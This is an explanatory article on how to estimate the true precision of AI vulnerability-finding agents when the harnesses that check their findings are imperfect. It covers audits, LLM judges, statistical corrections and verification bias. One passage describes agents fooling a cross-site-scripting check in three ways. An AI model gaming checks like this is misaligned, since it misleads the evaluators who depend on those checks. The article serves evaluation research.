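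One example of a false acceptance comes from HarfBuzz, a text layout library. The target vulnerability is a set of missing checks on the font tables that substitute one character shape for another. The model's PoC contains no such table. It crashes a different component, which reads another part of the font and uses an index without checking it. HarfBuzz's developers had fixed that bug in an unrelated change between the vulnerable and fixed versions, so the PoC crashed the old version but not the new one, and the harness accepted it. The PoC demonstrates a real defect, so the acceptance is an error only because the target condition is one particular vulnerability.

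To see how often this happens, Ding and Wu took one complete run of the model GLM-5.3 and classified its final PoC for every task in which that PoC crashed the vulnerable version:

| | Hits the target | Hits another defect | Too little evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 1,187 | 89 | 10 |
| Rejected (crashes both versions) | 20 | 124 | 5 |

In the remaining 72 tasks, there was either no PoC or one that caused no crash. The harness accepted 1,286 PoCs, a pass rate of 85.3%. If a PoC must also hit the target to pass, the rate falls to 78.8%. The lower rate counts the ten PoCs with too little evidence as failures, though some of them may have hit the target.

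For inputs that crashed the vulnerable version and received a substantive verdict, the table gives a harness sensitivity of 98% (1,187 / 1,207) and a specificity of 58% (124 / 213). The harness accepted about two in five wrong PoCs, but 93% of the accepted PoCs in this group were correct because 85% of the whole group was correct. In the worked example from the first section, where only 8% of findings were true, a harness with the same error rates would leave about 17% of accepted findings true.

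Many of the false acceptances stem from flawed task materials. When Ding and Wu found nothing wrong with the materials, 3.7% of accepted PoCs triggered a defect other than the intended one, compared with 40% when the description and the patch both pointed away from the intended defect, possibly because the model was following its instructions.

The 58% specificity is probably too high. Ding and Wu counted an accepted PoC as a hit without further review if it produced the same type of crash as the reference report, with the same three innermost functions in the project's code. This rule accounts for 782 of the 1,187 hits. Different defects can crash a program in the same functions, so some of the 782 are likely to be wrong. If 5% of them were, specificity would drop to 49% while sensitivity stayed at 98%. Every rejected PoC with a usable crash report went to a root-cause review, and this difference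 in treatment biases the comparison, as a later section explains. A language model did nearly all of the root-cause reviews, and no human has independently validated the verdicts.

### When the comparison is too strict

The 98% sensitivity also doesn't carry over to other programs. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 344 known vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and two browser engines, and compared three ways of judging the same PoCs. The first accepted any crash of the vulnerable version, the second also required the fixed version to exit cleanly, and the third had a language model read the logs from the vulnerable, fixed and latest versions. GPT-5.5 produced a crash on 116 kernel tasks and triggered the right vulnerability in 106 of them.

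| Harness | True PoCs accepted (of 106) | False PoCs accepted (of 10) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any crash | 106 | 10 | 100% | 0% |
| Crash, then clean exit | 50 | 2 | 47% | 80% |
| Language model reads the logs | 99 | 3 | 93% | 70% |

The first row is 100% and 0% because the table includes only tasks with a crash. On V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, the any-crash rule would have credited the same model with solving 58 tasks when it had solved 49.

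Over all the runs, the clean-exit rule discarded 204 of 464 true successes. Part of the difference from CyberGym comes from how the rule treats the fixed version, which must exit without any error code. The rule therefore rejects a PoC if the repaired program correctly stops with an error message, the test machine fails, or the patch is incomplete. The harness in the CyberGym run treats even a timeout on the fixed version as a pass.

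A rejected PoC can also be valuable. *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026) points out that an input which still crashes the patched program shows either that the patch is incomplete or that there is another vulnerability it doesn't cover. Such a crash is worth investigating when the goal is to find bugs rather than to score a benchmark.

### Planted secrets and "zero false positives"

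Dolan-Gavitt, whose talk promised agents with "zero false positives", bases his argument on how rare vulnerabilities are. He reports that asking a language model whether a vulnerability is real gives very high false positive rates, so he leaves the checking to ordinary code. The model only has to obtain the evidence, and it is flexible enough to do this on an unfamiliar target, for example by encoding an attack in the format a site expects. He accepts that models may one day do the checking too, because he attributes two AI laboratories' gold-medal results at the mathematical olympiad to models that verified their own work.

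The strongest evidence he describes is a canary, a string planted somewhere such as a file on the server, the database, an internal web server or another user's private profile. Returning the string is stronger proof than printing a success message because the agent must have got the string from somewhere.

A canary can still give false acceptances, because the agent may have obtained the string legitimately. Many home storage servers, for instance, are designed to let users read any file. If testers forget to change the default passwords, they also get many "solves" from agents that logged in as administrator. False rejections are common too, because a canary detects only flaws that leak information and misses those that let an attacker crash the server or delete data.

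Testers often can't plant anything because the target belongs to someone else. They then depend on weaker checks, and Dolan-Gavitt describes three times an agent fooled one of his. The check was for cross-site scripting, where an attacker gets a website to run their code in a visitor's browser. His harness opened a web address supplied by the agent and checked for a message from the code. One agent supplied an address that was itself code, which ran without involving the website. Another made the message seem to come from the right site, which was possible because the testers had switched off a browser protection. The third exploited a rule that accepted text in the browser's log as proof.

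Making such a check stricter lowers recall. To confirm that an agent can read files on a server, a harness could accept any request that returns the server's password file, which lets more false findings through. Or it could require a script that fetches any file the harness specifies, which misses more real vulnerabilities. *Antiproof* (2026) describes a system that sets the agent a challenge and accepts only a correct response. Reviewers can then focus on a small number of harnesses, one for each capability an attacker might gain, instead of on every finding. This saves a great deal of work, but a mistake in one harness would affect every finding it checks.

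The audits show that deterministic checking is not enough by itself. The scripts in Chen's collection, the message check in *PoC-Gym* and CyberGym's comparison of two versions all use ordinary code to judge findings, and all accept many false ones. A canary check guards against this by requiring evidence that the model can't produce without getting at a secret. None of the three studies tested canaries, which are the best of the deterministic checks, so whether they are enough remains open.

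The nearest thing to a test in the field comes from Dolan-Gavitt's company. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* covers nearly 1,060 reports that its system sent to companies offering rewards for vulnerabilities. It states that the companies confirmed every submission as real, but its own tally doesn't bear this out:

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 |
| Acknowledged ("triaged") | 303 |
| Duplicate | 208 |
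| Informative | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| New or pending | 158 |

The companies accepted 433 of the 678 reports that were neither duplicates nor undecided, or 64%. This rate doesn't measure harness error either. Many of the "informative" reports described real behaviour that a company's policy excluded, which is a difference in target condition. XBOW's staff had also reviewed every report before submission, and some of the harnesses used a language model. The false positive rate of the deterministic checks alone could be very low, but it can't be calculated from XBOW's figures.

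### Language-model judges

A language model can also serve as the harness, and what it bases its verdicts on matters a great deal. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) distinguishes how a verdict is computed from what gives it authority. The term "LLM as a judge" describes only how the verdict is computed. The judge may compare a finding with a documented vulnerability, which anyone can inspect, or, if it has no such record, rely on whatever the model learned in training.

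Judges do well when they are given the correct answer. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a judge decided whether findings matched known vulnerabilities and agreed with two human experts on 48 of 50. Both errors were false rejections. The researchers also checked every match the judge had accepted in the full evaluation and found one mistake. Lee and colleagues report 99.1% precision and 97.2% recall for their judge across all runs. However, the same manual review corrected the judge's errors and set the correct answers, so any error the reviewers missed would count as a correct judgment.

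A judge's published error rates do not always give its sensitivity, which is the share of true matches it labels "match". In *Beyond True or False* (2026), two researchers checked 400 verdicts by GPT-5 and found errors in 1.5% of its "match" verdicts and 9.0% of its "mismatch" verdicts. These rates are shares of the verdicts, so converting them to sensitivity requires knowing how many verdicts of each kind there are. If half of all verdicts are "match", sensitivity is 92%. If only one in ten is, sensitivity is 55%, because there are almost as many wrong "mismatch" verdicts as correct "match" verdicts.

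Judges are much less reliable without a known answer to compare against. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) inserted errors into the written reasoning behind vulnerability verdicts. Language-model judges caught between 10% and 91% of them, depending on the model and the step of the argument, and raised false alarms on up to 38% of clean records. For most steps, ordinary code could compare the reasoning with program traces, and it did at least as well with almost no false alarms. The researchers suspect that fluent prose around an error hides it from a model.

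In practice, the judge is often the same model that made the finding. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) had each model re-examine its own findings in a separate session. They use this step only to filter out noise, not as independent proof, partly because a model can reject its own true finding. They require a working proof of concept before reporting anything to maintainers.

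Moutesidis (2026), in *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes*, tried to measure how much a model verifier contributes compared with fixed rules. Moutesidis preregistered the experiment, in which an AI agent attacked two deliberately vulnerable practice applications in 40 runs. In half of the runs, a second model reviewed each finding against its evidence. Independently of that, half of the runs had deterministic rules that could lower a finding's severity, mark it as false, or limit what the verifier's verdicts could change.

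| Configuration | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 96.2% | 1.7% |
| Rules only | 100% | 0% |
| Verifier only | 98.9% | 17.5% |
| Both | 93.8% | 22.6% |

The deterministic rules marked no findings as false in any of the 40 runs. The model verifier did nearly all of the filtering, and even with both, more than three quarters of the false findings got through. The rules governed how severities and verdicts were handled and never re-ran an attack to see whether it worked, so these results don't count against Dolan-Gavitt's approach.

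With both components, the system kept 76 of 81 true findings, a sensitivity of 0.938. Moutesidis had required the lower confidence bound to clear 0.90, but it was 0.875. One true finding, an account takeover, was lost because the system had redacted part of the evidence to protect credentials, and the verifier rejected the finding when it couldn't quote the missing part. All of these rates depend on another model from the same family, which decided which findings were true, and a planned human check hasn't been done yet.

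The few suppressions in runs without a verifier came from simple text-matching filters that were always on. Across the study, these filters flagged five genuine findings as false, and the verifier restored three of them.

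## Correcting for a harness whose error rates are known

Once an audit has measured a harness's sensitivity and specificity, simple arithmetic converts the share of findings the harness accepted into the share that were true. But the measured rates can be unreliable, because audits tend to be small and often cover findings from a different model than the one being assessed.

### From acceptance rate to precision

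Write π for raw precision, the share of all findings that are true (the formula in the first section called it *p*). From here on, *p* is the acceptance rate, the share of all findings that the harness accepts. Of the true findings, which make up a share π, the harness accepts a fraction *Se*. Of the false ones, which make up 1 − π, it accepts 1 − *Sp*. Therefore

*p* = π × *Se* + (1 − π) × (1 − *Sp*)

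A laboratory that publishes its harness's acceptance rate as the model's precision is reporting *p* in place of π. The gap between them is the share of false acceptances minus the share of false rejections:

*p* − π = (1 − π)(1 − *Sp*) − π(1 − *Se*)

The two kinds of error cancel when π equals (1 − *Sp*) / (2 − *Se* − *Sp*), the break-even point. The acceptance rate overstates raw precision when π is below this point and understates it when π is above. Much of the recent work on this correction concerns language models that grade other models' answers, where a grade of "correct" corresponds to "accepted". *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, for which the break-even point is 75%. For the CyberGym harness it is 96%, so the acceptance rate is too high unless nearly every PoC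 is right. For the clean-exit rule in *SEC-bench Pro*, which rejects about half of the true PoCs, it is 27%, so the acceptance rate will usually be too low.

To recover π, rewrite the first equation as *p* = (1 − *Sp*) + π(*Se* + *Sp* − 1) and solve it:

π = (*p* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The numerator is the observed acceptance rate minus the rate expected if every finding were false. The denominator is the rate expected if every finding were true minus the rate expected if every finding were false.

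The denominator of the first section's formula for accepted precision is the acceptance rate, so accepted precision is simply π × *Se* / *p*.

Suppose a harness with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60 accepts 800 of 1,000 findings. Then π = (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.55, or about 0.73, and accepted precision is 0.73 × 0.95 / 0.80, or about 0.86. In numbers of findings:

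| | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 691 | 109 | 800 |
| Rejected | 36 | 164 | 200 |
| Total | 727 | 273 | 1,000 |

The 80% acceptance rate is neither the raw precision nor the accepted precision. The table also shows an estimated 36 real vulnerabilities among the rejected findings.

### When the correction breaks down

The denominator, *Se* + *Sp* − 1, is called Youden's index, or *J*. It is 1 for a perfect harness and 0 for one that accepts true and false findings equally often. The scripts that Chen audited in *From Runnable to Verifiable* had a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.45, so their *J* was 0.05. A harness with these rates accepts 55% of findings if all of them are false and 60% if all of them are true. An increase of 5 percentage points in the acceptance rate therefore moves the estimate of π from 0 (no findings are real) to 1 (all are real).

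Chance alone can produce much of that shift. With 1,000 findings and exactly known error rates, the 95% margin on π would be about 60 percentage points either way. Reducing it to 5 points would take roughly 150,000 findings. The error rates are also uncertain, and Chen's confidence intervals are wide enough that *J* could be negative.

Every error in the acceptance rate grows by a factor of 1/*J*, which makes *J* a convenient way to compare the harnesses from the audits:

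| Harness | *J* | Change in π when *p* changes by 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| *SEC-bench Pro*, language model reads the logs | 0.63 | 1.6 points |
| CyberGym, comparison of two versions | 0.57 | 1.8 points |
| *SEC-bench Pro*, crash then clean exit | 0.27 | 3.7 points |
| Moutesidis, rules and verifier | 0.16 | 6.1 points |
| Chen, scripts' own success messages | 0.05 | 20 points |

The estimator can also return impossible values. If the harness in Chen's audit accepted 80% of a new batch, the formula would put raw precision at 500%. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain that an estimate below 0 or above 1 means the acceptance rate could not have arisen from the assumed error rates at any value of π. Sampling noise can produce such an estimate when the true value is near 0 or 1. Otherwise, it is a sign that the error rates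 are wrong for this batch, and rounding the estimate to 0% or 100% would hide the problem.

Small calibration samples can easily produce negative corrected rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) corrected the verdicts of a judge that checks whether recommended items exist in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the specificity estimate was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The paper kept the uncorrected rates as its main result.

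*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studies an AI agent that takes food and drink orders, and an automated judge meant to catch conversations that go wrong. In one batch, the judge's pass/fail gate caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems that human reviewers found, and the running figure over several batches was about 18%. If a gate with 20% sensitivity flags 10% of conversations and never raises a false alarm, the corrected defect rate is 50%. If its specificity is 95% instead, the corrected rate is 33%. These are rough illustrations, because nobody had measured the specificity and the 20% is a share of problem types, not of conversations.

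In another batch the gate flagged none of 100 conversations, although reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. With *p* = 0 the numerator is *Sp* − 1, so the estimate is zero or negative whatever the sensitivity. A zero could still give an upper limit if the sensitivity were known to be reasonable. No flags in 100 conversations suggests a flag rate below 3%, which at 20% sensitivity would mean a defect rate below 15%. But this gate failed a conversation only when the agent returned nothing or broke a fixed rule. It did not use the judge's quality scores or written notes, so its sensitivity to these defects was effectively zero, and the absence of flags was no evidence that the conversations were sound. Similarly, if a memory-error harness flagged nothing in a batch of reported login bypasses, that would be no evidence that the reports were false.

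### Uncertainty in the error rates

Sensitivity and specificity usually come from a calibration set, a batch of findings for which there is both a harness verdict and an expert's verdict, with the expert's taken as the truth. If the calibration set has *m*₁ true and *m*₀ false findings, and the harness has judged *n* findings in the new batch, Edwards and colleagues give the variance of the estimate as

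[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + π² × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁ + (1 − π)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀] / *J*²

The first term is the sampling error in the acceptance rate, and the other two come from the calibration set. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors (square roots of the variance) on either side of the estimate. For the example with 800 acceptances, it depends heavily on the calibration set:

| Source of the error rates | 95% interval for π |
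|---|---|
| Known exactly | 68% to 77% |
| 100 true and 100 false findings | 64% to 81% |
| 20 true and 20 false findings | 56% to 90% |

Running the harness on more findings shrinks only the first term. With 100 true and 100 false findings in the calibration set, even a million new findings would leave a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

A medical example shows that a small calibration set can dominate the uncertainty in a corrected estimate. Of 225 pregnant women in an East African survey, 12 (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Edwards and colleagues' correction lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from no infections to about 10%. About four fifths of the variance comes from the specificity estimate, which was based on 32 uninfected people, one of whom had tested positive.

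Many published intervals leave out the uncertainty in the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* lists four common methods, three of which treat both values as known. The fourth, from Rogan and Gladen, includes the uncertainty but relies on a normal approximation that performs poorly. Lee and colleagues use a later version that in effect adds one success and one failure to each calibration group, so a harness isn't treated as perfect just because a small group contained no errors. In their simulations, with 200 calibration labels and a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, the intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never contained it, except near the break-even point.

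In the formula, uncertainty in sensitivity is weighted by π² and uncertainty in specificity by (1 − π)², so the best mix of true and false findings to label depends on π. When raw precision π is 8%, as in the first section's example, and the two error rates are equal, the best calibration set has about eleven false findings for every true one.

All of these intervals assume the findings are independent, but findings from one project may succeed or fail together. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) simulated eight equally good systems on 40 code repositories with ten tasks each. An analysis that treated the tasks as independent found a false difference between systems in 19% of simulations. Allowing for correlation between tasks from the same repository cut this to 3.5%.

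### Prediction-powered inference

If experts are going to label 200 findings, they could label a random 200 from the batch and report the share that are true. Lee and colleagues work out when calibrating the harness is a better use of the same labels. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to be above about 85%, and even then calibration is better only when π is not too close to 0 or 1. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models answered better, met the condition, though one judge did on an easier benchmark.

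Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, uses both sources. It starts from the harness's acceptance rate and corrects it by the average error that experts find in a random sample:

π = (acceptance rate among unchecked findings) + (average of truth − verdict among checked findings)

Truth is 1 for a true finding and 0 for a false one, and the verdict is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. Suppose experts check a random 200 of the 1,000 findings in the example, and find 22 false acceptances and 7 false rejections. On balance, the harness accepted 15 too many of the 200, or 7.5 percentage points. If it accepted 80% of the unchecked findings, the estimated share of true findings is 80% minus 7.5 points, or 72.5%, with no division by *J*.

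A refinement called PPI++ multiplies every verdict by a weight λ:

π = λ × (acceptance rate among unchecked findings) + (average of truth − λ × verdict among checked findings)

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it is the estimate from the experts' labels alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the verdicts are biased, and that a suitable λ makes it at least as precise as the experts' labels alone. If the harness is nearly worthless, the best λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the experts' labels.

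Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance of each method. Applied to the example, with 200 findings checked at random, their formulas give these margins:

| Method | 95% margin on π |
|---|---|
| Experts' 200 verdicts alone | ±6.2 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, error rates from the same 200 | ±9.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.9 points |
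| PPI++ with the best λ (0.55) | ±5.2 points |

The gain over the experts alone is modest because the harness is mediocre. Rogan–Gladen does worse than ignoring the harness, and it falls further behind as harnesses get worse. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, when sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++. On real votes from Chatbot Arena, with 10% of the votes used as labels, the Rogan–Gladen intervals spanned 76 to 96 percentage points, against 27 to 30 for PPI++.

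One advantage of Rogan–Gladen is that it can reuse old labels when raw precision changes, as long as the harness's two error rates stay the same. Prediction-powered inference needs fresh labels for each new model. Suppose the same harness, with the same error rates, checks a new model whose raw precision is only 20%. It accepts 51% of the findings. Rogan–Gladen gives (0.51 − 0.40) / 0.55 = 20%, which is correct. Prediction-powered inference with the old sample subtracts 7.5 points and gives about 44%, which is too high because the balance between false acceptances and false rejections has changed. Lee and colleagues show the same effect in simulation.

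### Error rates measured on other findings

Lee and colleagues defend that premise by arguing that the same judge scores both sets with the same prompt. A harness also runs the same code on every model's findings. But its sensitivity is an average over true findings, some of which are much easier to confirm than others, so it changes with the mix of easy and hard ones.

Medical researchers call this problem spectrum bias, or the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) reports that a test developed where a disease is common typically has lower sensitivity and higher specificity where it is rare. According to *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance*, these rates vary between populations because most tests apply a cutoff to a continuous measurement and because some populations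 have more severe disease than others. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* adds that specificity depends on which other conditions patients without the disease have, since some of these can cause a positive result.

A vulnerability that crashes the program on every run is easier to confirm than one that does so in a fifth of runs. False findings also vary in how easy they are to reject. A call to a function that doesn't exist will fail at once, while a faulty fuzz driver produces a genuine sanitizer report.

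Suppose a harness accepts every true memory error but only half of the true logic flaws. If 90% of a model's true findings are memory errors, harness sensitivity is 95%. A newer model finds as many logic flaws as memory errors, and sensitivity drops to 75% without any change to the harness. Ameur and colleagues derive the resulting error in the corrected estimate. With "old" for the calibration set and "new" for the batch under study, it is

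[π(*Se*new − *Se*old) + (1 − π)(*Sp*old − *Sp*new)] / *J*old

Suppose sensitivity falls while specificity stays at 60%, and the newer model has a raw precision of 80%, up from 73%. The harness accepts 68% of the newer model's findings, and correcting with the old error rates gives an estimated precision of 51%, so the better model appears far worse. A fall in specificity would raise the estimate instead, so the two changes can cancel, but nobody could tell from the acceptance rate.

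There is little direct evidence from security. *QASecClaw* (2026) describes a language model that filters the alerts of a conventional code scanner. The filter did well on most types of weakness, but for trust boundary violations, where a program mixes trusted and untrusted data, it removed 48 true alerts along with all 26 false ones. The paper also reports a total of only 40 lost true alerts across all types, which contradicts the 48, so its figures show the direction of the effect at most. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) tested how well language models rate the severity of bug reports. Median accuracy ranged from 29% for unrestricted file uploads to 63% for access control flaws, but most types had only 5 to 18 reports, and rating severity is a different task from telling true findings from false ones.

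The evidence from judges of other tasks is stronger. Ameur and colleagues cite, but did not rerun, an earlier analysis of web-browsing agents. In that analysis, three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes when the agent's record was short and 18% to 48% when it was long. Length may not be the cause, since long records may differ in other ways. Applying error rates from the other agents shifted an agent's corrected success rate by between −19 and +10 points. Chen and colleagues found that one judge's *J* was 0.43, 0.31 or 0.14 depending on which two models it was comparing, though each estimate used fewer than 50 labels, so some of the spread is probably noise.

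Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly reuse can go. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions with known answers, and a judge, Mistral Large, assessed their reasoning. Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate. The judge recognised 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Fiedler then estimated Gemma's lead in several ways:

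| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting with shared error rates gave a worse estimate than no correction, with a narrow interval that made the wrong answer look certain. Separate error rates removed most of the bias but left an interval too wide to use. PPI++ got the direction of the difference right but overestimated its size. Fiedler also proves that PPI++ can't avoid the problem, because it gives unbiased results with another model's labels only if λ is 1/*J*, which makes it identical to Rogan–Gladen.

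Fiedler recommends estimating *J* separately for each model and treating a clear difference as a reason not to share error rates. The biology data fail this check, but passing it does not guarantee that sharing gives accurate results. On mathematics questions, the difference in *J* could have been due to chance, but sharing error rates still gave Qwen an 8.9-point lead when the two models were practically tied. The check also requires labels for every model, so much of the labeling effort saved by sharing is lost.

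Running the harness several times and taking a majority vote doesn't solve this, and it can widen the gap in accuracy between easy and hard findings. Ameur and colleagues point out that voting makes a judge more accurate on cases it usually gets right and less accurate on those it usually gets wrong.

A more promising remedy is to estimate error rates separately for each kind of finding, correct each group and add up the results, but this requires many labels. Ameur and colleagues simulated agents whose runs fell into 48 groups, and required at least five successes and five failures per group. Even with 4,800 calibration labels, only 80% of the runs fell into groups with enough data, and the average error was 7.7 points. Having experts check a random 12% of the new runs reduced the error to about 2 points. For a team with some expert time available, checking a random sample of the new model's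 findings is therefore safer, because it doesn't depend on old error rates still holding.

### Bounds in place of exact rates

When nobody can check the new findings, perhaps because the published results include only the harness's totals, an evaluator may still be confident that the error rates lie within certain ranges. In the example with 800 acceptances, suppose sensitivity is between 85% and 98% and specificity is between 50% and 70%. The lowest estimate of π combines the highest sensitivity with the lowest specificity, and the highest estimate does the reverse. Raw precision is then between 63% and 91%, and accepted precision between 77% and 97%, before any allowance for sampling error. Reporting these ranges instead of a single figure such as 73% shows how much uncertainty about the error rates affects the estimates.

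Economists used this approach early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when the accuracy of the tests was uncertain. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) obtained wide bounds that still ruled out the idea, popular at the time, that the infection was about as deadly as flu. Bounds can sometimes be tightened without making them less credible. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) shows that when sensitivity and specificity are measured against an imperfect reference, the data rule out many combinations of the two within their ranges. Ignoring this makes the bounds on prevalence wider than necessary.

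A new class of bug with no calibration data needs its own bound. If a fifth of the findings belong to such a class, one can correct the other four fifths and let the share of true findings in the new class be anything from 0% to 100%, which gives a range for π that is 20 percentage points wide. In an example from Ameur and colleagues, the range was 44.5% to 64.5% and contained the true value of 52.5%. Applying the error rates from familiar cases to the unfamiliar ones gave 43.1%, which is outside the range.

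Bounds can also supplement a small set of labels. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, search for the combination of failure rate, sensitivity and specificity that best fits both the experts' labels and the judge's verdicts, while keeping the judge's error rates within limits taken from the labelled data. The method reduced mean squared error by up to 9% compared with methods such as PPI++, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped cases by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

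If the limits exclude the true error rates, the estimate is biased, and collecting more data doesn't remove the bias. The analysis by Shen and colleagues also indicates that when true cases are rare, a mistake about specificity distorts the estimate more than an equal mistake about sensitivity, by a factor of (1 − π)/π. At a raw precision of 8%, that factor is about eleven.

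## When only some findings are checked

Most of the methods in the previous section rely on a sample of expert-judged findings and assume that it resembles the rest. But reviewers tend to start with the findings that look most serious, or to read only those that the harness accepted. The findings they skip then differ from the ones they check, which distorts the results even if the reviewers make no mistakes. This distortion is called verification bias.

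### Partial and differential verification

Partial verification bias arises when only some cases undergo the reference standard, and the result of the test under study affects which ones. It is common in medicine because the best reference standards are often invasive. For example, doctors confirm a blocked heart artery with angiography, which involves threading a tube into the blood vessel and injecting dye. They are reluctant to do this to someone whose heart scan looked normal. A study that leaves out patients who didn't have angiography loses most of the people whose disease the scan missed, so it overestimates the scan's sensitivity. It also loses most of the healthy people whom the scan correctly cleared, so it underestimates the scan's specificity.

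Verification bias can be very large. Pavlou and colleagues describe a study in which one type of heart scan had a raw sensitivity of 98% and a raw specificity of 13%. Correcting for the selective use of angiography changed these to 65% and 67%. Broemeling (2011), in *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

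Differential verification means that every case is checked, but not all against the same reference standard. A 1990 study of lung clots, known as PIOPED, shows how filling in missing checks can create this problem. It compared a lung scan with angiography of the lung's blood vessels. Of 131 patients whose scans were normal or nearly so, only 57 had angiography. The percentages that Pavlou and colleagues report imply that 52 of these 57, or 91%, had no clot. The other 74 patients showed no sign of a clot during a year of follow-up. Counting them as clot-free raises the figure to 126 of 131, or 96%, but uses follow-up instead of angiography as their reference standard.

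Leaving out the 74 patients risks partial verification bias, since doctors presumably sent the patients they were more worried about for angiography. Including them introduces differential verification, because a year without symptoms is weaker evidence than a clear angiogram (a small clot can dissolve unnoticed). The investigators concluded that the true figure was between 91% and 96%, and probably closer to 96%. But 96% is the highest value consistent with the data, and it is correct only if none of the 74 had a clot.

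Checks of AI findings are prone to both problems. Verification is partial when reviewers see only the accepted findings. It is differential when outside experts judge some findings and maintainers judge others, or when accepted and rejected findings get different scrutiny. The latter happened in Ding and Wu's audit of CyberGym, where many accepted inputs passed on a matching crash report alone.

### Anthropic's dashboard

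The largest public example is the dashboard of 2 November 2026, where Anthropic gives a true positive rate of 94.2% (6,009 of the 6,376 findings that outside firms had reviewed). As Cornelißen points out, the reviews cover only 17% of the 37,966 candidates, so the rate gives no information about the rest.

Without any assumption about the other 31,590, the data still set limits on raw precision. If none of the unreviewed candidates were real, raw precision would be 6,009 / 37,966, or 15.8%. If all of them were, it would be (6,009 + 31,590) / 37,966, or 99.0%. Between these limits, the answer depends on what one believes about the unreviewed candidates:

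| Share of unreviewed candidates that are real | Raw precision over all candidates |
|---|---|
| 0% | 15.8% |
| 25% | 36.6% |
| 50% | 57.4% |
| 75% | 78.2% |
| 94.2%, the same as the reviewed ones | 94.2% |
| 100% | 99.0% |

Raw precision would be below one half only if fewer than 41% of the unreviewed candidates were real. That would be a steep drop from 94.2%, and nothing Anthropic has published suggests it, but the dashboard data don't rule it out. These limits also assume that every verdict by the firms is correct under the firms' broad definition of a real bug.

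The obvious shortcut is to apply the 94.2% to everything. That would be reasonable if the firms had reviewed a random sample, but Anthropic gives priority to findings of high and critical severity. Its figures from May 2026 show how strongly. At that point the firms had confirmed 1,726 of 1,900 reviewed findings, or 90.8%. Anthropic also reported that its model had rated 6,202 of 23,019 candidates high or critical, and that reviewers had assessed 1,752 of these. Subtracting gives approximate figures for the rest:

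| Model's severity rating | Candidates | Reviewed | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High or critical | 6,202 | 1,752 (28%) | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Medium or low | 16,817 | about 148 (0.9%) | about 139 (94%) |

A serious finding was about thirty times as likely to be reviewed as a minor one. Nearly three quarters of all candidates were in the group that reviewers had rarely checked.

This could bias the published rate in either direction. A model may investigate a serious flaw more thoroughly before reporting it, which would make the reviewed findings more reliable than the others. It may also exaggerate to reach a high rating, which would make them less reliable. The small sample in the second row suggests that the reviewed findings are less reliable. Weighting the two rates by the number of candidates in each group gives about 93%, slightly above the published 90.8%. However, this assumes that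 the 148 were typical of the 16,817, and Anthropic has not explained how those 148 were chosen. They may have been unusually clear cases, or come from a few projects that asked for a thorough review.

Anthropic itself extrapolated more cautiously. It took the share of findings that reviewers had confirmed as both real and serious (1,094 of 1,752) and applied it only to the 6,202 candidates that the model had rated high or critical, which gave nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities. Staying within one severity group removes the most obvious difference between reviewed and unreviewed findings. The estimate still depends on the assumption that reviewers did not favour critical findings over high ones, or those with a working exploit over those without. Without that assumption, the number could be anywhere from 1,094 to 5,544.

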